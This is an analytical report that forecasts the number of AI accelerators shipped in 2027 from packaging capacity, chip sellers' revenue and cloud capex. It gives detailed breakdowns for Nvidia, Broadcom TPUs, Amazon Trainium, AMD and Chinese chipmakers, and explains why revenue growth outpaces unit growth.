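The mix of TPU models matters even more than the margin. $12 billion buys 2.9 million TPUs at the v6e's price of $4,100, but only 1 million at the v7's price of $12,000. Epoch AI learned from industry experts that production switches quickly from one TPU generation to the next. When it revised its model to reflect this and updated its margin assumptions, its estimate of TPU computing capacity rose by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

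For Amazon, the best evidence is the company's statement in February 2026 that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, which adds an error of perhaps 10%. Epoch AI had earlier put the total at about 2.5 million, based on Project Rainier, the group of Amazon data centres that serves Anthropic. It estimated the number of chips at two sites from satellite images and company statements, then scaled up by guessing the sites' share of all Trainium2 chips. A later version of that calculation gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure is near the bottom of the range.

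AMD reports revenue from its Instinct GPUs and server CPUs in one data-centre segment, so Epoch AI has to estimate the GPU share before it can divide by a price. For the third quarter of 2025, it puts that share at 40–53% of $4.34 billion, or about $2 billion. At $25,000 per GPU, that is around 80,000 GPUs.

### The latest totals and their errors

Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it covers sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. The number of packages is easier to derive from the price and spending data in its analysis of price-performance.

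| Chip | Spending in 2025 | Price used | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 (B200) | $64.8 billion | $37,200 | 1.7 million |
| GB300 (B300) | $64.9 billion | $43,200 | 1.5 million |
| H100 and H200 | $18.7 billion | $26,000 | 0.7 million |
| H20 | $6.5 billion | $11,400 | 0.6 million |
| TPU v6e | $9.1 billion | $4,100 | 2.2 million |
| Trainium2 | $4.4 billion | $4,000 | 1.1 million |

Those six rows total nearly 8 million chips. Other accelerators, including the TPU v7 and chips from AMD and Huawei, bring total spending to about $196 billion. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) puts the 2025 market at $220 billion, but that figure includes AI CPUs.

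The TPU v6e accounts for less than 5% of the money but more than a quarter of the chips in the table. A small error in the revenue from a cheap chip can therefore change the total number of chips as much as a large error in Nvidia's revenue. Another $4 billion of v6e sales would add about a million accelerators, while the same amount of GB300 sales would add fewer than 100,000.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000, up 65% from the second quarter. Their combined computing capacity grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer TPUs are more powerful. Across all chip designers, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

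Epoch AI's usual 90% range around a median of 800,000 chips would be about 530,000 to 1.2 million. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because Nvidia publishes its compute revenue.

### Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028

A forecast of Nvidia's 2027 sales starts with its revenue for fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. Nvidia (2026) reported $81.6 billion for the first quarter and $96.2 billion for the second. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the third quarter, and it expects $130 billion in the fourth, give or take 3%. The four quarters total $423.7 billion.

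Kress told investors in November to expect revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, as NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reported. The calculation is

$423.7 billion × 1.75 ≈ $741 billion

finanzen.at's *Nvidia Could Generate $741 Billion in Revenue Next Year* (2026) gives the same total. To reach it, Nvidia would have to grow by about 15% every quarter. It grew by 18% and 20% in the last two quarters and expects 12% in the next.

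Much of the $741 billion is for products other than accelerators. The first segment to subtract is Edge Computing, which covers Nvidia's products for PCs, cars and robots. Its revenue was $8.2 billion in the October quarter, 42% more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would be about $44 billion in fiscal 2028.

Networking's share of data-centre revenue is harder to estimate. It was 16% in the quarter to October 2025, but networking sales were growing by 162% a year while compute sales grew by 56%. A share of 20% is a reasonable guess for fiscal 2028.

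The remaining compute revenue includes software, cloud services and CPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that Kress expects CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. Only CPUs that Nvidia sells separately should be deducted, because the price per GPU already includes the CPUs inside Nvidia's racks. Nvidia also has $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds that let it share their rental income, which can add revenue without adding GPUs. A 10% deduction allows for all of this, but the figure is a judgement.

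| Step | Deduction | Revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Total, fiscal 2028 | | $741 billion |
| Remove Edge Computing | $44 billion | $697 billion |
| Remove networking (20%) | $139 billion | $558 billion |
| Remove separate CPUs, software and other products (10%) | $56 billion | $502 billion |

That last deduction should also cover sales of the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for running AI models that Nvidia began producing in volume in 2026, because its price differs from a GPU's. The deduction makes the total slightly too low, since it leaves the LPX out of the accelerator count.

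### What the guidance covers

Guidance is what a company tells investors to expect. It doesn't commit Nvidia to making a certain number of chips or its customers to buying them. For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia expected revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, and its revenue was 7% above the midpoint. A 7% error in fiscal 2028 would add about 700,000 GPUs if prices didn't change. Companies have some reason to set guidance low, because investors tend to react badly when results fall short.

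Nvidia's growth forecast also depends on what its suppliers can make. *Nvidia prevê alta de 70% na receita para ano fiscal de 2028* (2026) reports that when Kress first forecast 70% growth in August, she said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling and that growth would be much higher without supply limits. Analysts had expected 44%. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia raised the forecast to 75% partly because it expects to secure extra manufacturing capacity. A forecast based on this guidance therefore depends partly on how much capacity Nvidia expects to have.

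Nvidia said its third-quarter and fourth-quarter forecasts exclude data-centre compute sales to China, and the forecast for fiscal 2028 presumably does too. When Nvidia could legally export its China-specific chips, they made up around 15% of its sales. If exports resumed, H200s already in stock would add to the number of GPUs sold. New GPUs made for China might add little, because they would use parts that Nvidia could put into GPUs for other customers.

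Revenue also comes later than production. Nvidia described its Vera Rubin platform as ramping into full production in August, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of July. In the next quarter, Nvidia earned nearly $20 billion in revenue from the platform. If networking made up 20% of that and the rest came to $50,000 per GPU, Nvidia sold about 320,000 Rubin GPUs.

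### Which price to divide by

A published price may cover a GPU alone, a board with two GPUs and a CPU, or a complete rack. Epoch AI collected Blackwell price estimates from the bank HSBC and from SemiAnalysis, along with reported statements by Nvidia and its customers.

| What the price covers | Origin | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| B200 alone | Huang, March 2024 | $30,000–40,000 |
| GB200 board, two GPUs and a CPU | HSBC | $30,000–35,000 |
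| GB200 rack, 72 GPUs | HSBC | $36,000 |
| GB200 rack, 72 GPUs | SemiAnalysis | $44,000–49,000 |
| GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | HSBC | $42,000 |
| GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | Reported purchase by Apple | $51,000–55,000 |

Price estimates for the same product also vary with the buyer and the date. Apple is a small customer for these racks and probably paid more than a hyperscaler would. By September 2024, Nvidia had reportedly cut the price of an H100 to between $20,000 and $23,000. Six months earlier, analysts had estimated $25,000 to $40,000.

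The price used to divide revenue should cover the same equipment as the revenue. Nvidia's compute revenue excludes most of the networking in a rack, and server makers such as Dell supply some of the other parts. Epoch AI therefore uses $33,000–42,000 for a GB200 and $38,000–49,000 for a GB300, which is less than many of the rack prices per GPU. Dividing $502 billion by $35,000, a typical price for a B200 alone, gives 14.3 million GPUs. Dividing it by $55,000, the top of the range for Apple's racks, gives 9.1 million.

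Most of Nvidia's GPUs in fiscal 2028 will be Rubins, but Nvidia has not published a price for them. A forecaster can estimate it from production cost, as Epoch AI does for TPUs. A Rubin's 288 gigabytes of HBM would cost about $9,000 at the price TrendForce expects for 2027. Adding roughly $3,000 for logic, $1,700 for packaging and $800 for smaller parts gives a production cost of about $14,500. If Rubins earn the 72–73% gross margin Nvidia expects for fiscal 2028, the price would be about $53,000.

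That calculation could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI applied it to the B200 and got $25,000 to $32,000, below Huang's range. But Nvidia may pay less for memory than the market average, because it has signed long-term contracts. A middle estimate of $50,000 is 16% above the midpoint for the GB300. It is also higher than the Nvidia price in the capex calculation, partly because the estimate includes the CPUs and boards that Nvidia sells with its GPUs.

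### How the price rise changes the count

Nvidia has absorbed higher component costs in fiscal 2027 to honour orders it had already accepted, and expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the fourth quarter. It plans to raise prices for fiscal 2028 but has not said by how much or on which products.

Raising the margin from 71.5% to 72.5%, as forecast, would take a price rise of only 3.6% if costs stayed the same, but 24% if the cost of each product rose by 20%. The size of the price rise therefore depends mostly on component costs, especially memory.

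| Average revenue per GPU | Change from GB300 midpoint | GPUs in fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| $43,200 | none | 11.6 million |
| $50,000 | +16% | 10.0 million |
| $54,000 | +25% | 9.3 million |
| $60,000 | +39% | 8.4 million |

TechInsights's January 2026 forecast implies a similar price trend. The company expects the market for AI CPUs and accelerators to grow by 35% a year in value and 18% in volume, so average revenue per chip would rise by about 14% a year.

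Kress announced the price rise on the same call as the 70% growth forecast, so the forecast presumably includes it. Dividing the forecast revenue by the old prices would then count part of the price rise as extra GPUs. But if Nvidia later raised prices by more than it had planned, the forecaster should increase the revenue forecast and not the number of GPUs, because the supply would be the same.

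The middle case is 10 million GPUs, with a range of about 8 to 12 million. The range allows for prices between $42,000 and $60,000, revenue growth between 65% and 85%, and errors of four percentage points in each of the last two deductions. Price contributes most of the uncertainty.

Converting this to calendar 2027 means replacing the last month of fiscal 2028 with a month at fiscal 2027's average monthly revenue. That reduces revenue by about 4% and leaves 9.6 million GPUs.

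### Broadcom

Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $16.7 billion in the third quarter of its fiscal 2026, and the company expects $21.7 billion in the fourth, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said AI revenue could double the following year.

The full-year figures come from a weaker source. *Anthropic and OpenAI to Overtake Google as Broadcom's Top AI ASIC Clients*, an article on a little-known website, reports that Broadcom projects $115 billion for 2027 and $230 billion for 2028. The $115 billion figure is consistent with a doubling if Broadcom earned about $19 billion from AI in the first half of fiscal 2026.

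If these are fiscal years, calendar 2027 covers the last ten months of one and the first two of the next. Assuming a steady rate within each year, the calendar total is

$115 billion × 10/12 + $230 billion × 2/12 ≈ $134 billion

XPUs have usually made up 65–70% of Broadcom's AI revenue, and 70% of $134 billion is $94 billion. If the projection is already for the calendar year, XPU revenue would be about $81 billion instead.

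Choosing a price per TPU is difficult because Broadcom now sells some TPUs in complete racks. *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025) reports that Anthropic placed rack orders worth $10 billion and $11 billion. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* puts Anthropic's demand at one million TPUs or more. If the orders covered one million, each TPU would cost $21,000, including its share of the rack. Anthropic also rents TPUs through Google's cloud, so the orders probably cover fewer than a million TPUs at more than $21,000 each.

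TPUs that Google buys as modules should cost less, perhaps $16,000 each once Broadcom passes on higher memory costs. An average price of $18,000 for all XPUs gives 5.2 million accelerators, while $13,000 gives 7.2 million and $25,000 gives 3.8 million. These totals include the chips that Broadcom makes for OpenAI and Meta.

Broadcom's customers often state their plans in gigawatts. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* reports that Anthropic wants 5 gigawatts of chips in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028. Suppose a TPU is rated at one kilowatt and needs two kilowatts including its share of the rest of the data centre. Then 5 gigawatts means 5 million TPUs if it counts only the chips, or 2.5 million if it counts the whole site. At $21,000 each, 5 million TPUs would cost $105 billion, which is more than all the XPU revenue in this calculation. The 2.5 million figure is therefore more plausible,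 unless the revenue projection is much too low.

### AMD and the other sellers

Broadcom's revenue doesn't include TPUs from Google's other chip partner, MediaTek. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 3.6 million TPUs from MediaTek can be used for these, but Morgan Stanley derives its figures from packaging orders, not revenue.

AMD's past GPU revenue is an estimate, so any figure for its 2027 sales is rough. Selling 800,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would bring in $24 billion, about three times its annualized GPU revenue in the third quarter of 2025. That seems achievable because AMD has new products and large customers. Oracle alone planned an initial deployment of 50,000 MI450s, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

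Amazon bought about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025. If its Trainium spending grew at the rate TrendForce forecasts for the nine largest cloud companies' capex, it would be 3.3 times as high in 2027 as in 2025. That would buy 3.6 million chips at the 2025 cost per chip, or 2.4 million if that cost rose by half. A reasonable middle estimate is 2.5 million. The 2 million extra GPUs that Amazon plans to install over the next few years belong in Nvidia's total.

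For Chinese sellers, production targets are easier to find than revenue forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and that Cambricon, a smaller Beijing company, sold 110,000. Huawei reportedly planned to double output of its main chip in 2026, and Cambricon had a target of 500,000. If Huawei doubled its total output and Cambricon met its target, the two companies would make 2.1 million in 2026, and 50% growth would bring that to about 3 million in 2027. Even past output is very uncertain, since the US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at only 200,000.

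| Seller, millions of accelerators in 2027 | Low | Middle | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.9 | 9.6 | 11.7 | Revenue guidance |
| Broadcom | 3.8 | 5.2 | 7.2 | Revenue projection |
| MediaTek | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Morgan Stanley's unit forecast |
| Amazon | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | Past volumes and capex growth |
| AMD | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Allowance |
| Other sellers outside China | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Allowance |
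| Chinese sellers | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Past volumes and targets |
| Total | 18.3 | 25.2 | 32.4 | |

The rows share some risks. For example, if memory costs more than expected, Nvidia's and Broadcom's prices will both be higher and both counts lower. A range of 21 to 30 million for the total allows for this. If the errors in the rows were independent, the range would be about 22 to 28 million.

This calculation uses 2027 revenue figures only for Nvidia and Broadcom, which account for 59% of the middle total. The estimate for the other 10.4 million accelerators is the part of the forecast most worth improving, since one good disclosure can change it substantially. For example, Amazon's statement about Trainium2 led Epoch AI to cut its estimate by more than 40%.

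## Comparing the two forecasts for 2027 and explaining the gap

The two methods give nearly the same number of AI accelerators for 2027. The capacity-based forecast is 26 million, and the spending-based forecasts are 24 million from AI server revenue and 25 million from chip sellers' revenue. The larger gap is between growth in revenue and growth in chip shipments. Nvidia expects its revenue to rise by about 75%, but DIGITIMES expected it to ship only 18% more GPUs, and has since lowered that forecast. Most of the difference comes from higher component prices, larger packages and the other equipment Nvidia sells with each GPU.

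### The ranges side by side

| Forecast for 2027 | Accelerators, millions | H100-equivalents, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: packaging, logic wafers and HBM | 26 (21–30) | 110 (90–125) |
| Spending: AI server revenue | 24 (19–31) | 100 (80–130) |
| Spending: chip sellers' revenue | 25 (21–30) | 115 (95–135) |
| Spending: nine cloud companies' capex only | 19 (14–26) | 80 (60–110) |

The first three rows cover the whole world, and their ranges all include 21 to 30 million. The last row is lower because it leaves out other buyers.

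The number of H100-equivalents depends on the mix of chips. A Rubin GPU is worth about 8.8 H100s in 8-bit work and a Blackwell GPU about 2.3, according to Nvidia's specifications. The average TPU is worth 2.5, based on Epoch AI's figures for the third quarter of 2026, and the calculation uses the same weight for most other custom chips. The remaining weights are assumptions: 8.8 for AMD's newest GPUs, 1.3 for Trainium and 0.5 for Chinese chips. The average accelerator in DIGITIMES's mix is worth 4.2 H100s.

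Nvidia accounts for a third of the packages in that mix but nearly two-thirds of the computing capacity. The forecast from sellers' revenue has fewer accelerators than the capacity-based one but a million more Nvidia GPUs, so it gives more H100-equivalents. The number format matters even more, because in 16-bit work a Rubin equals only about four H100s, which would cut the capacity-based total from 110 million to about 70 million. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured, the total would rise from about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to a little over 60 million in 2027, so much of the jump to 110 million comes from Rubin's 8-bit speed.

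The close totals also hide some disagreement about who makes the chips.

| Designer, millions of accelerators in 2027 | DIGITIMES's mix | Sellers' revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.6 | 9.6 | +1.0 |
| Google and smaller designers outside China | 9.6 | 9.3 | −0.3 |
| Amazon | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| AMD | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Chinese designers | 3.7 | 3.0 | −0.7 |
| Total | 26.0 | 25.2 | −0.8 |

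Using IDC's lower forecast of server sales would widen the gap. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) puts worldwide server revenue at $1.02 trillion in 2027, while TrendForce's figures imply about $1.14 trillion. Subtracting the same $216 billion for ordinary servers from IDC's total leaves $805 billion for AI servers. At the same accelerator share and price, that buys 21 million accelerators instead of 24 million. The two firms disagree mainly about growth. IDC expects the server market to grow by about 46% in 2027, while TrendForce's totals imply 78%.

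### Splitting spending growth into its parts

Spending on accelerators can rise because buyers get more of them, because each one costs more, or because the same budget has to cover more of something else. The three effects multiply:

spending growth = unit growth × price growth × growth in everything else

Each term is a ratio of one year to the year before, so growth of 20% enters as 1.20. The last term is total spending divided by spending on the units. Suppose a company buys 20% more accelerators at a 25% higher price, while accelerators fall from 50% of its budget to 45%. Its spending grows by

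1.20 × 1.25 × (50 ÷ 45) ≈ 1.67

or 67%. Adding the three percentages would give only 56%.

The split is accurate only if all its figures cover the same products, buyers and period. Figures from published forecasts seldom do, so the last term includes errors from these mismatches as well as real spending on other things.

### Nvidia in 2027

Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's demand for CoWoS wafers to rise from 780,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2027, or 54%, according to 华尔街见闻. Nvidia expects revenue growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, which covers almost the same period. Revenue per wafer would therefore rise by about 14%:

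1.75 ÷ 1.54 ≈ 1.14

With the unrounded figure of 1.222 million wafers, the increase is 12%.

But wafers are a poor stand-in for GPUs. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts 9.1 million accelerators from Nvidia, 18.2% more than in 2026. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's demand for CoWoS-L, which its GPUs use, to grow by 40% to 910,000, as 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *台积电订单排名出炉*. The article gives this figure in chips, but the unit must be wafers. These estimates divide the 75% into four factors.

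| Factor | Change, 2026 to 2027 | Share of revenue growth |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs shipped | +18% | 30% |
| CoWoS-L wafers per GPU | +18% | 30% |
| Additional wafers for CPUs and switch chips | +10% | 17% |
| Revenue per wafer | +14% | 23% |
| Nvidia's revenue | +75% | 100% |

Selling more GPUs accounts for less than a third of the revenue growth, with shares calculated using logarithms because the factors multiply. Scaling up the 7.7 million GPUs of 2026 by revenue growth would give 13.5 million for 2027, nearly 5 million more than DIGITIMES now expects.

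According to 聯合新聞網, DIGITIMES attributes the slow growth in units partly to Nvidia's restricted access to China and the rising cost of complete racks. It also expects Google's and Amazon's own chips and AMD's new racks to take some spending from Nvidia. In December, DIGITIMES cut its forecast to 8.6 million units, which lowers unit growth to 12% and raises growth in revenue per GPU from 48% to 57%.

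The table is less exact than it looks because its figures come from different forecasters at different times. In May 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated Nvidia's demand for that year at 875,000 wafers, according to 鉅亨網's *台積電成最大贏家！AI封裝重構半導體格局、大摩點名CoWoS、CPO、WoW三大技術*. With that figure as the starting point, wafer demand grows by 37% and revenue per wafer grows by 28%, twice the central estimate.

Morgan Stanley's own GPU forecast implies even slower unit growth. In July the bank expected Nvidia to ship 5.4 million Blackwells and 2 million Rubins in 2026, then nearly 7 million Rubins in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網. Unless Nvidia keeps selling Blackwells in 2027, its shipments would fall by about 5% while its revenue rises by 75%. But Morgan Stanley made this forecast a month before Nvidia gave its first guidance for fiscal 2028. Nvidia has since secured more capacity, so both the wafer and GPU figures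 may be too low.

In 2026, by contrast, Nvidia's revenue and its use of CoWoS wafers grew at similar rates. Revenue is on course to rise by 96%, from the $215.9 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for fiscal 2026 to about $424 billion. Wafer use roughly doubled, from Epoch AI's estimate of around 377,000 to Morgan Stanley's estimate of 780,000. Revenue per wafer therefore fell by about 5%. A forecaster relying on 2026 would have concluded that revenue and wafer use grow together.

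### The cloud companies in 2026

The nine cloud companies' capex should rise by 106% in 2026, according to TrendForce's October forecast. In August, TrendForce expected AI server shipments to rise by nearly 31%, as Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* reported. Capex per AI server would then rise by 57%:

2.06 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 1.57

TrendForce's later shipment forecast of 32.2%, given by EconoTimes, changes this only to 56%.

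According to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*, about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion in spending was due to rising component costs. Without that increase, the plan would have been $165 billion, so higher costs raised it by 15%. If the other eight companies faced the same increase, removing it leaves a factor of 1.37.

Some of that remainder must come from larger servers. DIGITIMES expects accelerator shipments to rise by 64.5% in 2027, but TrendForce expects about 36% more AI servers. The number of accelerators per server would then rise by 21%. The next table assumes the same increase in 2026, for which no matching pair of forecasts exists.

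| Factor in 2026 | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers shipped | 1.31 | TrendForce |
| Component prices | 1.15 | Microsoft's extra cost |
| Accelerators per server | 1.21 | Assumed equal to 2027 |
| Unexplained | 1.13 | Remainder |
| Capex of nine cloud companies | 2.06 | TrendForce |

The unexplained 13% comes to about $110 billion of 2026's capex. Cloud companies probably spent part of it on buildings that will hold later years' servers, and part on ordinary computing. Some may also have gone to advance payments that suppliers demanded.

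The unexplained part could easily be larger, because the shipment forecast covers every buyer of AI servers and the capex forecast covers only nine companies. Those companies' share of AI servers has probably fallen, because Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose by 71% in the year to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, far less than its sales to other customers. If deliveries to the nine companies rose by 25% in 2026 instead of 31%, the unexplained part would be 18%.

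For 2027, TrendForce expects AI server revenue to grow by about 92% and capex by 60%. With DIGITIMES's growth in accelerators, the split is

1.645 × 1.17 × 0.83 ≈ 1.60

Revenue per accelerator rises by 17%, while the ratio of the nine companies' capex to AI server revenue falls by 17%. Either buildings and other equipment take a smaller share of these companies' budgets, or other buyers take a larger share of the servers. Capex growth of 60% is close to accelerator growth of 64.5% only because these two changes roughly cancel out.

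The 17% also understates the rise in the price of a given chip. Custom accelerators, which are usually cheaper than Nvidia's, make up 59% of DIGITIMES's total for 2027, up from about 46% in 2026. That shift holds down the average price even as each kind of chip becomes more expensive.

### Which drivers matter most

Component prices, especially memory prices, seem to explain the largest part of the gap. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports a cost of revenue of $20.5 billion in the first quarter and $24.1 billion in the second. Nvidia's third-quarter margin and fourth-quarter guidance imply another $29 billion and $37 billion. The total is $111 billion, or $14,400 for each of the 7.7 million GPUs shipped in 2026.

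For fiscal 2028, revenue of $741 billion at a 72.5% gross margin implies costs of $204 billion, or $22,400 for each of 9.1 million GPUs, an increase of $8,000 per GPU. At TrendForce's prices, the 288 gigabytes of HBM in a Rubin would cost about $4,900 more in 2027 than in 2026, allowing for packages that fail. Higher HBM prices would then account for about 60% of the increase. The share may be lower, because Nvidia has long-term contracts for memory and its costs also cover products other than GPUs.

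If Nvidia keeps a 72.5% margin, it needs $3.64 of revenue for every dollar of cost, so $4,900 of extra memory cost would add nearly $18,000 of revenue. Its total revenue per GPU would rise by about $26,000, from $55,000 to $81,000.

Other component prices have smaller effects. A Taiwanese broker expects TSMC to charge about 10% more for AI chip wafers in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網. That would add about $300 to the cost of a Rubin with $3,000 of logic.

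Prices have also risen much faster than volumes in the rest of the server market. IDC expects server revenue to grow by 54% in 2026 on about 12% more units, which would raise revenue per server by 38%. IDC attributes most of the growth to richer configurations and higher component costs. Part of the 38% comes from AI servers, which cost far more than ordinary ones and are a growing share of the total. IDC expects memory prices to keep rising through at least the second half of 2027.

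TrendForce's revisions during 2026 are further evidence. Between May and October, it raised its forecast of the nine companies' capex by 15%, from $830 billion to $957 billion. It raised its forecast of growth in AI server shipments from 28% before August to only 32.2%, or about 3% more servers. Most of the additional $127 billion therefore went on higher prices or things other than AI servers.

Dell is an exception. Its AI server revenue doubled in the year to July 2026, and EconoTimes reports that the company attributed this mainly to selling more units and less to higher prices. Price rises had therefore not reached every buyer by mid-2026. Nvidia was also still honouring old prices, and its increases take effect only in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. Price rises should therefore affect revenue more in 2027, even though memory prices as a whole are rising more slowly. 聯合新聞網 reports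 that DIGITIMES expects memory makers' revenue to grow by about a third in 2027, after more than quadrupling in 2026.

Larger packages are probably the second-largest cause of the gap. They add little to a GPU's cost, perhaps $500 for a Rubin compared with a B300, but they reduce the number of GPUs per wafer. If Nvidia needed no more CoWoS-L per GPU in 2027 than in 2026, its 910,000 wafers would make about 1.7 million more GPUs, provided it had enough dies and memory. Package size may not explain all of the 18% increase in wafers per GPU, because Nvidia may have reserved more wafers than it will use.

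DIGITIMES expects substrates, the boards on which the finished packages sit, to grow too, in both area and number of layers. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, will expand its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. That is far more than Nvidia's unit growth, though Nvidia may also be moving orders to Kinsus from other suppliers.

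Sales of complete racks rank third. A B200 costs about $35,000 by itself and $45,000 as part of a rack, so a shift towards racks raises revenue even if Nvidia sells the same number of GPUs. Morgan Stanley expects 90,000 racks in 2027, enough to hold 6.5 million of the nearly 7 million Rubins it forecasts. If only half of 2026's GPUs went into racks, the shift would raise the average price by about 11%. The increase would be smaller if Nvidia was already selling most of its GPUs in racks.

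CPUs and networking add to what Nvidia earns from each data centre. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress, the finance chief, put the revenue available to Nvidia per gigawatt at $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. The Vera Rubin figure includes CPUs, several kinds of networking and Groq accelerators. At 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU, a gigawatt holds 400,000 Rubins, so $40 billion is $100,000 per GPU. Her written commentary implies a similar figure for a planned OpenAI site in Ohio, where about 1.5 million GPUs would bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion.

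Nvidia earns that much only from customers who buy everything from it, and Huang said on the call that customers can mix and match. If they all bought the full set, Nvidia's $697 billion of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2028 would correspond to 7 million GPUs. Although 7 million is close to a minimum, it suggests that the 9.6 million calculated from Nvidia's revenue is too high and that DIGITIMES's 8.6 million is more likely. Using DIGITIMES's count would reduce the total calculated from sellers' revenue to 24.2 million.

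CPUs and networking contribute less to Nvidia's growth in 2027 than the figures per gigawatt suggest. Nvidia's older Grace CPU brought in just over $5 billion in the year to July, and the company sees demand for about $20 billion of server CPUs. If CPU revenue doubles from a level between those figures, it accounts for at most $20 billion of the $317 billion growth in revenue. Networking revenue grew by 18% in the quarter to July, the same rate as data-centre revenue as a whole, so its share had stopped rising.

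The last factor is the cost of buildings and power. Huang said that a gigawatt of data centre cost about $30 billion five years ago and costs $60 billion now. If Nvidia's part grew from $18 billion to $40 billion, the rest grew from $12 billion to $20 billion, which is only about a quarter of the total increase. Construction may have mattered more in 2026, when it could account for much of the unexplained 13%.

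### Nvidia's supply commitments as a cross-check

Nvidia's supply commitments, the components and factory capacity it is already obliged to buy, grew from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in October.

| Commitments due in | As of July 2026 | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
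| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

The $203 billion due in fiscal 2028 is almost exactly the cost of sales implied by Nvidia's guidance:

$741 billion × (1 − 0.725) ≈ $204 billion

A margin of 72% or 73% gives a result between $200 billion and $207 billion. The match suggests that Nvidia has ordered enough to supply its forecast sales, but this evidence is weaker than it seems.

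Three months earlier, Nvidia's commitments fell far short of what the growth forecast required. The $87 billion then due in fiscal 2028 would support only $316 billion of revenue at the same margin, less than the revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2027. Commitments for fiscal 2028 rose by $116 billion over the next quarter, while the growth forecast rose only from 70% to 75%. Nvidia can keep signing orders for fiscal 2028 until the year ends, so the total could soon exceed the implied cost of sales.

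The purchases due in a period can also differ greatly from the cost of what Nvidia sells in it. In October, Nvidia had $69 billion of supply commitments due in the last quarter of fiscal 2027, but its guidance for that quarter implies a cost of sales of only $37 billion. Much of the $32 billion difference may pay for parts it will sell in fiscal 2028, just as some of the $203 billion may pay for chips it sells in fiscal 2029. Cost of sales also includes expenses that don't appear among supply commitments.

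The commitments are a poor guide to the number of GPUs, because much of the money is for memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts the memory purchases at up to $160 billion, the whole increase in commitments in the quarter to July, but Nvidia says only that the increase was primarily for memory. Because HBM prices are rising so fast, a forecaster who treated growth in commitments as growth in the number of parts would overestimate output.

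The guidance also depends partly on the commitments. Kress told analysts that Nvidia's confidence in its growth forecast comes partly from the supply it has already secured, so the two numbers would match fairly well even if the plan behind them were wrong. Still, a sharp fall in orders would leave Nvidia with parts it had promised to buy, so it has a strong reason to keep production close to the plan.

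### How independent the methods are

The capacity-based and spending-based forecasts use some of the same data, and the companies they describe share plans. Agreement between the forecasts is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* is the clearest case of shared data, because it derives its component figures from Epoch AI's chip sales figures. If Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia's GPUs were 10% too high, its estimates of Nvidia's GPUs, CoWoS wafers and HBM would all be about 9% too low but still consistent with one another.

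Epoch AI estimates the total supply of packaging and memory separately, which allows one real test of its chip counts, since accelerators cannot use more of either than factories make. In 10,000 simulations of 2025, the four designers' use of CoWoS packaging almost never exceeded supply, and their use of HBM exceeded it about 5% of the time. The test can detect a chip count that is much too high but not one that is too low.

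The 2027 forecasts have several inputs in common:

- DIGITIMES's split between designers determines how much packaging and memory the average accelerator needs. It also helps set the average price used to convert AI server revenue into chips.
- The total from sellers' revenue includes Morgan Stanley's 3.6 million TPUs from MediaTek, a figure that comes from packaging orders.
- TrendForce's HBM prices affect both the average accelerator price and the estimated price of a Rubin.

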